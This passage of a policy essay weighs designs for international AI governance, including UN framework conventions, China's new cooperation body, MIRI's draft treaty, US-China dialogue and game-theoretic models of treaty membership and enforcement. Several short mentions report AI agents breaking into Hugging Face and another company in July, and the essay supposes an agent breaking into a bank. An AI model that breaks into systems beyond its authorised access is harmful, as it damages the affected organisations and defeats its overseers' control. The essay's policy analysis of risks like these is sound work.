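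Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide what to do about the one-year deadline. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) regard the choice of successor as critical for global AI governance.

### How a framework convention works

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly in late September that the UN might approach AI as it had approached climate change, and that states should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", according to The Irish Times. He also raised the idea of an institution to set common technical standards.

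A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, institutions and procedures and leaves most of the demanding obligations for later. It usually creates a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties, and requires parties to report on their actions. The conference then negotiates protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty with its own ratifications and conditions for taking effect, so a state can belong to the convention but decline a protocol. Technical figures often go into annexes, which the parties can change by a quicker procedure.

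The UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding national limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for industrialised countries, but it took effect only in 2005, and the United States, a party to the convention, never ratified it. Agreeing a convention first and limits later worked much faster for the ozone layer. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985 without limiting any chemical, and two years later they agreed limits in the Montreal Protocol, which took effect at the start of 1989. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can also tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, which must include majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The change then binds every party without a new round of ratification. Parties to an AI protocol with a similar rule could lower its compute threshold every year as algorithms improved.

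A framework convention makes it easy for reluctant states to join by letting them put off the main decision, which is whether to restrict their own AI developers. An AI convention might begin by defining a serious incident and requiring parties to report one. A first protocol could then require developers to test models before release. A second could limit the size of training runs and take effect only when both the United States and China had ratified it. Kenya would give up almost nothing by accepting all of this, because it has no frontier developer to restrain. The United States could join the convention and take part in every conference while refusing both protocols.

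Agreeing a convention first and a protocol later may also be too slow. The ozone negotiations took nearly four years to get from an agreed convention to limits in force, and the climate negotiations took almost thirteen. If AI agents kept improving for four years at the rate the UN panel estimated, they would be handling software tasks at least a hundred times larger when the first protocol took effect than when the convention was agreed. Singapore could reply that negotiators can draft a convention and its first protocol at the same time.

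States can also use a framework convention without opening the talks to every state. The Council of Europe (2024) called its AI treaty a framework convention, and the preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share its members' values. A coalition of democracies could write its rules in the same form and add protocols as it grew.

### China's position and its new organisation

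A large part of the appeal of a universal negotiation is that China, which a coalition of democracies would leave out, supports an agreement under the UN. At the Security Council in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, which The Irish Times reads as a reference to Pax Silica, and said that every country should be free to choose AI products according to its needs and the market. President Xi Jinping made similar points in July. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he wanted AI to stay under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI or putting one country's security above that of others.

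These positions suit China's interests. If no country could invoke national security to restrict trade in AI, American chip controls would lose their justification and Chinese companies would have more customers. A consensus rule would let China block any text it disliked. Fu and Xi may also be sincere about human control, but neither speech, as reported, commits China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

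China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". According to the ministry, 29 countries signed on 16 July, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries among the other founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

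The ministry's announcement mentions no power to test models, inspect laboratories or penalise a member. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which summarises the founding agreement, describes a council that makes decisions, a secretariat that carries them out, and the right of any state to join. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as a platform for cooperation and a response to developing countries' wish to close the digital divide.

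The World AI Cooperation Organisation is open in some ways and exclusive in others. Any state may join, apparently without having to change how it governs itself or regulates AI. The organisation does not yet seem to reserve any benefits for members. Although Xi announced 5,000 training places in July, he offered them to developing countries generally. In these respects the organisation is more open than Amodei's coalition would be. But 29 states settled the text and later members sign it as it stands, which is also how a coalition of democracies would grow. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) presents the organisation as the centre of a Chinese-led path opposed to an American one based on export controls. If China began to reserve chips or its best models for members, the organisation would become a club in the full sense. At present it requires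 little of its members and has little to withhold from anyone else, so it could not do much to restrain a frontier developer. Kazakhstan has joined it and also signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, so at least one government does not think it has to choose between them.

### Can 193 states agree on anything strong?

Critics say a universal negotiation would take years and produce very little. The talks on autonomous weapons, which governments have just extended to 2028, are a fair example of what they fear. People who favour the UN have three replies.

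The General Assembly can adopt a treaty text by vote, without consensus. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that has such weapons has joined it. An AI treaty adopted over American objections could easily end up without the United States. Voting also conflicts with the hope of bringing China in, because China says it wants a framework based on consensus. Consensus would give both China and the United States a veto, and the United States opposes global governance of AI. The UN's supporters would therefore have to give up either a strong text or much of their claim to have China's support.

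Another reply is to let a small group write the draft. The General Assembly could open the negotiation and then ask about twenty states to write the text: the United States and China, the main chipmaking countries, and some of the exposed states that Ryan wants at the centre. All the members would see the drafts and approve the result. This would save a lot of time, but it works only if the other states trust the group. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, a few leaders wrote an accord, several states that had been left out objected, and the conference took note of it instead of adopting it. A group that all the members had chosen in advance would have a better chance of getting its text accepted. This approach is also quite close to starting with the great powers, as some people propose, except that the other states would have appointed the group.

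The last reply is that opt-in protocols let willing states go ahead without waiting for everybody. This works far better for incident reporting, which could start with thirty states, than for a limit on automated AI research. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that national and regional rules cannot handle, and that international action might be achievable on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Although a treaty on that alone would not slow any laboratory, it would give a government like Mottley's the right to know when an AI agent had broken into a bank in another country, before the same thing happened in its own.

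## The case for starting with the United States and China

A limit on how far companies may advance AI achieves little unless it covers the companies near the frontier. Supporters of starting with the United States and China therefore think membership should depend on the capacity to build dangerous systems. The two governments would first agree on the limits, whatever each thinks of the other's politics, and then extend the agreement to all other countries.

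For now, the United States and China have most of the computing power, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says their companies lead frontier development by a wide margin. Even Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development, accepts that China would have to sign an agreement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, thinks important groups may ignore the idea of pacing until one of the two governments takes it up. It adds that a deal needs mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

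Whether the self-interest exists depends on what each side thinks it would gain by cheating. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares the two countries to hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, mutual racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Each then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner gets lasting military superiority, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Amodei's image of marines facing medieval swordsmen implies a high value for racing alone. Researchers at MIRI would put that value below zero, because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, including its makers.

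### MIRI's two-member council

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models much smaller than today's best.

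An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Scher and colleagues expect to add states that have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate because ASML is based there. Taiwan would be another, but China would be very unlikely to accept it. The council would stay small because an agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments have to approve a change. If the United States and China were the only members and had equal votes, the council could not act against either of them, and neither would probably accept less protection than that.

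Ordinary membership would be as wide as possible. Other parties would accept the same bans, allow monitoring of their large groups of chips, and help with, or at least not obstruct, measures against development in non-member states. In return, they could keep using AI chips under supervision. They would not initially have a seat on the body that runs the agreement.

The same limits could be combined with a different governance structure. A companion draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has almost the same thresholds but a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and a conference of all the parties elects the other ten, spread fairly across regions. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto. Eight members could therefore order an inspection of an American data centre over US objections.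 Small states would prefer this council, but it is hard to imagine the US Senate or the Chinese leadership agreeing to it.

Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by both powers could attract nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused would first face sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Under the draft treaty's first article, only parties may own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the parties could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Because the treaty would not bind outsiders, the parties would have a much stronger legal basis for refusing to sell them chips than for shutting down their data centres.

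This plan has one advantage over a democracies-first coalition. McFaul argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that developing countries that depend on Chinese goods and investment will not sort themselves into an American bloc and a Chinese one. If Washington and Beijing offered the same terms, those countries would not have to choose. They would also have no rival supplier to turn to, so the penalties would be far more severe than any that one power could impose alone.

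An agreement between the two powers alone would not be enough for long, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries adopted an unenforced pause, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Better algorithms also spread capacity, and they cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The largest group of chips that anyone could keep unmonitored under the draft is equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a group would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but after four more years of threefold improvement, it could match the result in under a month. By then, the capacity to build dangerous systems would no longer be limited to two countries, or even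 twenty.

The draft therefore restricts not only large training runs but also research into better algorithms. The research restriction is its most intrusive provision, and the case for starting with two powers depends on it more than supporters usually admit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and make some kinds of authoritarian abuse easier, though they think the present course is worse in that last respect. They also accept that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet.

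### How to get Beijing to agree

MIRI's plan depends on both governments becoming frightened enough to agree. Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, would have Washington apply pressure before then. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) presented collaboration as the rational response to China's progress. By October 2026 they wanted to back the call for collaboration with a threat to throttle Chinese AI. The threat is meant to bring China to an agreement, whereas MIRI's penalties would fall mostly on third countries after the two powers had agreed.

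Their other condition, that China will not accept permanent second place, is hard to put into a treaty. If both sides froze their AI at its current level, China would stay behind until the freeze ended. A low cap on training would come closer to equality because it would hold new American and Chinese models to the same size. American companies would still have better existing models and more chips to run them on.

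Washington could put pressure on China through chip controls or broader trade measures, but chip controls are more promising because chips are where the United States has its clearest advantage. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. An offer to relax such rules would be valuable to China, though perhaps less so than Americans assume. In January 2026 Washington began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, case by case. Beijing has reportedly said it will approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, as Esposito and Sergi (2026) note in *Technology Restrictions Have Become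 a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But people still smuggle Nvidia's chips into China, so demand for them remains.

Broader trade pressure has a poor record. American tariffs on most Chinese imports reached 147.6 per cent in April 2025, and China blocked shipments of rare earths, metals that carmakers and electronics companies need, according to The Wire China's *Trump’s Board of Trade Move Signals the U.S. has Given Up on* (2026). The two sides then made a truce. China could retaliate this way again, and American data centres also depend on many Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.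 Other countries may resist too. In 1993, when the Clinton administration threatened Japan with tariffs to make it accept import targets, other Asian governments sided with Japan because they feared being next. Washington dropped the targets after 18 months. Pressure could still work for AI, because the United States was asking China and Japan for economic changes they did not want, whereas China may want limits on AI for its own safety.

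A bigger obstacle is that Washington has not offered the trade. Bessent describes the race with China and the safety talks as "two very different" matters, but Salib and Goldstein's approach requires the United States to link them.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two governments have held talks about AI throughout the autumn. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported a first dialogue meeting in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. American and Chinese officials had also met about AI in 2024, under President Biden. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping that September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's new name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"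 dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would have to tell each other.

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the arrangement contains no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent was due to discuss safety protocols and testing standards with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen, but their earlier talks had produced little, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with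 China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first standard is broader. An air-defence system that fires at an incoming missile without waiting for an officer would break it, but perhaps not the second. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz observes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

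The understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with Biden in Lima in November 2024. The Lima understanding covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not give details or a timetable, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

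None of this binds either country to limit development, and neither has promised to cap a training run, hold back a model that fails a test or slow automated research. Scher and colleagues would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency and add restrictions later, so the incident channel could become the first stage of something like their plan. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, likewise suggested starting by sharing information about risks, without expecting an agreement. But the two governments would probably have set up the same channel even if they intended to go no further.

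Some Chinese officials may also see arms control as a contest that the weaker side loses. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### The case for waiting

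The Trump administration objects to global rules partly on principle. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Kratsios took the same position at the Security Council. Bessent gives a security reason, saying that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On this view, a treaty that slowed those laboratories would weaken American defences.

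The attack on Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's own agents, so staying ahead cannot be the whole defence. Bessent himself says human control of major military operations has "nothing to do with competition", which means he accepts that rivals can agree on some limits while still competing. He has not explained why a required test before release could not be another such limit.

Leicht makes a more careful case for waiting in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay that predates these talks. He thinks governments cannot agree in advance on institutions for a technology when they disagree so much about its importance. The United States needs little from others, because it could regulate most of the relevant companies through its own institutions. Inspection would expose secrets that both powers increasingly guard. A negotiation would also take years, and each time a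 government recognized a new effect of AI, it would reopen what its officials had settled. He cites the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation and almost failed once heads of government saw it as economic policy.

Leicht expects agreements to be narrow and to follow a shock. The naval powers limited their battleships in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for a bigger fleet. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed one danger from one country. He therefore wants researchers to stop designing grand institutions and write short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt quickly in a crisis.

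The events of autumn 2026 fit this account fairly well. A serious incident in July, in which agents from the leading American laboratory broke into another company, was followed by a narrow arrangement between two leaders, with no new institution beyond a dialogue. Since the main result between governments was only an incident channel of uncertain scope, a shock large enough to produce real limits might do terrible damage first.

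Scher and colleagues also argue against pausing later, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and governments could easily wait too long. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspection. Chips will also have spread to more places by then, some perhaps secret. Leicht could accept all of this and still say that governments will not act sooner. The disagreement is mostly about politics, and his advice to have texts ready is sensible whichever side is right.

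Others think governments should regulate at home before they negotiate abroad. A state cannot credibly promise that its companies will pass tests if it has no testers and no law that lets it stop a release. The United States is still in the early stages of building a system of oversight. At a meeting on 3 December, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Until those measures are in place, foreign inspectors would have little to inspect.

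This is a good reason to start domestic work immediately but a weaker reason to delay talks. Fear of China is one of the main arguments against strict American rules, and fear of the United States may be a similar obstacle in Beijing, so each government could wait indefinitely for the other. Each can also make its laws conditional on the other's. For example, Congress could pass a limit on automated AI research that takes effect only when the president certifies that China has adopted a comparable one.

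### If both powers refuse

If neither Washington nor Beijing will accept limits, middle powers could try to pressure them. Leicht doubts that they have the leverage. He also thinks their governments know and care less about AI than the US and Chinese governments do, and that both powers would see any attempt as a scheme to catch up. The Finnish–Norwegian call, which 32 states had joined by November, weakens his claim that middle powers care less, but his doubt about their leverage is harder to answer.

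Suppose those states agreed to admit only models that independent evaluators had tested, and to sell chipmaking machines only to countries that capped training. The European Union could enforce the rule on models fairly well. It has about 450 million consumers and already has a law that lets it fine providers of general-purpose models. American companies would probably accept testing to keep that market. But the rule would cover only models sold in Europe. A developer could train a much more capable model in Texas, use it for automated research and never offer it in Europe. European companies would also suffer if developers withheld their best models, including those that find security flaws.

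The rule on machines would reach further because ASML has a monopoly, but it would work slowly. TSMC could keep producing chips on the machines it already has, at least until they needed parts and servicing, so the rule would at first slow the growth in chip supply. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, so a threat to withhold them would fall mainly on the United States and its suppliers. ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego, so the US government could halt production of the machines.

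The coalition would be stronger with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply many of the materials, memory chips and finished processors that AI companies need. But all three rely on the United States for their defence, and none was among the call's first signatories. Retaliation would also favour the United States, because much of the small share of computing power outside the two leading countries depends on American chips. Singapore signed the call in September, and in November it appeared on the list of countries that need licences to buy those chips.

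A threat that would hurt the countries making it this much is credible only for modest demands. Middle powers could plausibly use it to require independent tests and incident reports as a condition of sale, because American companies could comply cheaply and some already say they want such rules, but not to force a cap on training.

Diplomatic pressure would require much less from governments. Leicht suggests that Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India, which have a history of negotiating, could offer neutral ground if their officials understood AI well enough. These countries could train evaluators whom both powers might accept, and draft a short agreement on testing or incidents for Washington and Beijing to sign after the next serious accident. This would take a few dozen specialists and perhaps a year, and no government would have to risk its supply of chips.

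## How membership affects enforcement

The United States and China could sign a short agreement after an accident and then ignore it. International law offers little help against a state that does this. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept the penalty, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

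A treaty on frontier AI would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must expect to do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking or leaving it, given how the others would respond. The number of states that can belong depends mainly on how much each member gains when another joins.

### Ten states and a coalition of four

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how large a self-enforcing agreement can be. Suppose ten identical states could each limit their AI developers. A state that does so loses 3.5 in growth and military strength, but the added safety is worth 1 to every state, including itself. A state that restrains its developers alone therefore ends up 2.5 worse off. If all ten do so, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, ending up 6.5 better off. But a state that stayed outside while the other nine restrained their developers would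 gain 9 and lose nothing.

In Barrett's model, states first decide separately whether to sign. The signatories then decide together what is best for their group, and each outsider decides for itself. An outsider never restrains itself, because doing so would leave it 2.5 worse off whatever the others did. The signatories restrain themselves only when there are enough of them to make it worthwhile.

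| States that restrain | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders |

A coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing their restraint, so they would stop, and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to nothing. If a fifth state joined, its gain would fall from 4 to 1.5. In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above the ratio of the cost of restraint to the benefit to each state. Here that ratio is 3.5. The ten states together gain 26 out of a possible 65.

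All ten states could sign a treaty under which everybody would go back to racing if one state left. No state would leave if it believed the others would do this. But the other nine could still gain 5.5 each by keeping their limits, so after a departure they would probably agree to keep them. Because states can always renegotiate, Barrett concludes that a treaty cannot rely on a punishment that the states imposing it would all rather drop.

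In the model, fewer states join when cooperation would benefit them more. If each state gave up 9.5 by restraining itself, all ten would join, because nine would lose by restraining themselves without the tenth, but they would gain only 5 altogether. If each gave up 1.5, the ten could gain 85 altogether, but only two would join.

Barrett's model does not determine which four states join. If the ten states decide in turn, the first six stay out, knowing that the last four will then have to join. A government can therefore gain by announcing early that it will never sign. The American rejection of global regulation at the Security Council could have that effect, whatever its motive. Real states also differ far more than those in Barrett's model, and an agreement among four states with no frontier developers would not restrain frontier AI development.

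A club benefit can hold a larger group together. When all ten states are members, each gains 6.5 plus the value of the benefit, while a state that left would gain 9 and lose the benefit. A benefit worth at least 2.5 is therefore enough to keep a state in. This threshold is the same for a coalition of any size, because a state that joins always gives up 3.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint. The arrangement works only if members lose nothing by withholding the benefit. Members that would lose sales by cutting off a former member have a reason to forgive it, which weakens the threat.

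Barrett adds that a treaty strong enough to stop states leaving will also stop them cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is act as it would outside the treaty. He assumes that other members can see what a cheat does. In the coalition of four, a member would gain 0.5 by complying and nothing by leaving openly, but 3 by cheating in secret, because the other three would continue to restrain themselves. Much AI work happens inside companies, so secret cheating could be a bigger problem than withdrawal, depending on the chance of detection.

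### When one missing state spoils the result

Now suppose that restraint brings no benefit unless all ten states restrain, in which case each receives 10. This would be true if any one of them could build a system that escaped control and endangered everybody. If all ten join, each still has a net gain of 6.5. In a coalition of nine or of four, each member loses 3.5. An agreement that leaves out one capable state is then worse for its members than no agreement.

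Free riding has also disappeared. A state that left the full coalition would lose 6.5 and gain nothing, so it needs no penalty to stay, but it does need confidence in the others. Restraint benefits a state overall only if the chance that all the others will also restrain themselves is above 35 per cent. If the nine others decide independently, each has to be about 89 per cent reliable. That threshold falls to 59 per cent if only three states can build the system, and to 35 per cent if only two can. This is a good argument for the United States and China to act while few others can build such systems. A clause that delays the treaty until every capable state has ratified would save members from having to restrain themselves before the others join, though it would not protect them from a party that later cheated.

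Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate the disease. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides on a paper by Barrett, presents the eradication as a success, but adds that free riding can return when states do not know where the threshold for catastrophe lies. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for AI. A government whose developer is two years behind the leaders could conclude, perhaps correctly, that its own restraint made no difference.

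Incident reporting helps even if some states stay out, because each report is useful on its own. The same is true of most testing before release, since each dangerous model that a government blocks is one fewer for criminals to use. A single holdout could defeat a ban on superintelligence if MIRI's researchers are right about the danger. A limit on automated AI research is almost as vulnerable, though the parties can ignore developers too far behind to catch up. A cap on training compute could belong to either group. If nine states can delay a dangerous system for several years by capping training, the cap is useful even though the tenth refuses.

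When several states hold copies of the same AI model, its weights are only as secure as the least careful state keeps them. *The Corona-Pandemic*, which models cooperation on public health, finds that when the weakest effort determines the outcome, states cannot sustain more effort than the least willing of them would choose for itself. The others might therefore do better to pay for that state's security than to spend more on their own.

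### Whether to start with a few states

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal made three conjectures about membership. They expected states to restrict membership when enforcement is difficult, so that states that don't contribute can't share the benefits. They also expected states to restrict it when governments are unsure of one another's intentions, because a demanding entry condition shows which ones are serious. They expected broader membership when the main dispute is over who gets what, because more members can make more trades.

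Frontier AI has all of these problems, so the conjectures conflict. Difficult enforcement and doubts about Chinese or American intentions favour a small group, while the quarrel over access to chips and models favours a large one. The subjects could be separated, with a few states negotiating limits and many negotiating access, but the small group could then no longer offer access in return for restraint.

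The number of members also affects an agreement's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. Barrett quotes their claim that governments are "avoiding deep cooperation" because they cannot or will not take on the burden of enforcement. By this reasoning, even perfect compliance with an AI treaty would change little if the treaty required only the tests that companies already run.

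*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three authors, argues that states can get a deeper agreement by starting with those that want the most cooperation and admitting others as their preferences move closer, because reluctant states then cannot weaken the rules at the beginning. Amodei's coalition would grow in roughly this way. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov find reason to expect large founding groups to agree on less in trade agreements, but they do not expect the same problem in follow-up agreements. That is encouraging for coalitions that expand, provided the first members achieve something by themselves. If one capable outsider can undo their work, they may not have time to expand.

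A treaty can sometimes add members without weakening its obligations. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same level of policy. When they can adopt different levels, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems. An AI treaty could require the United States to test every model above a threshold and require Kenya only to report incidents, so admitting Kenya would not weaken the American obligation. Setting different levels would help little between the United States and China, the leaders in AI, because neither is likely to accept a lower cap than the other's.

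Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that treating a treaty's depth as a single quantity is probably misleading, since treaties differ in design features such as how specific their obligations are. A state might accept a precise duty to report incidents but refuse a vague duty to "ensure" that AI is safe, especially if an outside body would interpret the vague one.

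A broad, shallow treaty is sometimes better than a narrow, deep one. Barrett finds in *Consensus Treaties* that countries will often do better with a treaty they all join, even though its terms must be modest enough to keep them in. In the first worked case, ten states that each restrained 40 per cent as much would produce the same total gain as four states restraining fully. In the second case, the ten states would produce no gain if the remaining 60 per cent was enough to build the dangerous system.

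The number of treaties matters in a similar way. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends climate talks among the twenty or so largest emitters, and predicts that emissions will fall even if those talks break up into two or three competing treaties. Rival groups led by Washington and Beijing could likewise each collect incident reports and do some good, but they could not limit automated research unless both adopted the limit.

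Another option is to tailor separate deals to individual states. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single treaty, by offering every state the same terms, gives some states more than they need to join and others too little. Separate deals avoid that waste but take more work to negotiate. Because so few states host frontier developers or make essential chip equipment, separate deals with them might be manageable for AI, with a simpler common treaty for everyone else.

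### Penalties for staying outside

The best-known quantitative study of this kind of club is about climate policy. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) simulated a treaty whose members set a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. He found that only coalitions that cut emissions very little are stable without penalties, but that a large coalition can be stable if it imposes small tariffs on non-members.

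Nordhaus divides the world into 15 regions and calculates whether the United States gains by joining when the carbon price is $25 a ton and the other rich countries have already joined. With no tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. This gain corresponds to the 2.5 in the ten-state example. If members impose a 4 per cent tariff on outsiders, the United States loses $8.6 billion a year outside and gains $35.5 billion inside, so joining is worth $44.1 billion a year.

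Much of that gain comes from tariffs the United States would impose on countries still outside, so it would shrink as they joined. If every other country had joined and the tariff were 2 per cent, the United States would lose about $10 billion in trade by staying out, which is still more than the $8.2 billion, but only by a small margin.

Tariffs have an advantage over most sanctions in Nordhaus's model because a small tariff benefits the countries that impose it, so members would want to carry out the threat. A ban on chip exports instead reduces the seller's revenue and may help a foreign competitor. Governments may still impose one for security reasons, but a promise to deny chips is harder to keep for decades than a promise to collect a tariff.

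Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue that they would, since a country hit by tariffs usually gains by retaliating. China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 are a recent example.

Retaliation changes the result for the ten states. Suppose trade with each partner is worth 1, and that members and outsiders stop trading with each other. A state that joins keeps its trade with members and loses its trade with outsiders, and a state that stays out does the reverse. Restraint still leaves a member a net 2.5 worse off, so a state gains by joining only if members outnumber the other outsiders by at least 2.5. At least six of the other nine states therefore have to join first. If fewer do, each state does better outside, and the attempt can end with a trade war and no restraint.

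A clause on entry into force reduces this risk. The treaty could take effect only when six of the ten states had ratified it. States that ratified early would have no obligations until then, and after that the other four would want to join. The Montreal Protocol combined such a clause with restrictions on trade with non-members.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran an experiment in which groups of five students at two German universities could keep trade separate from contributions to a public good or make trade conditional on contributing. When any one player could impose the link and the gains from trade were low, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. When the link required four votes and bound the players who voted for it, three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. With high gains from trade, even the link that one player could impose worked in 15 of the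 19 groups that tried it.

The experiment's binding vote made success likely by design, and its participants were students playing for a few euros rather than governments. But the experiment is relevant to Amodei's plan because a small coalition that penalises outsiders immediately takes the risk that the binding vote removed. A coalition could instead set out its penalties in advance and apply them only once enough large economies had joined. For frontier AI, who joins would matter more than how many join, because a bloc that included the United States, China and the European Union would leave most outsiders with few other large trading partners.

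### Whether chips are a strong enough benefit

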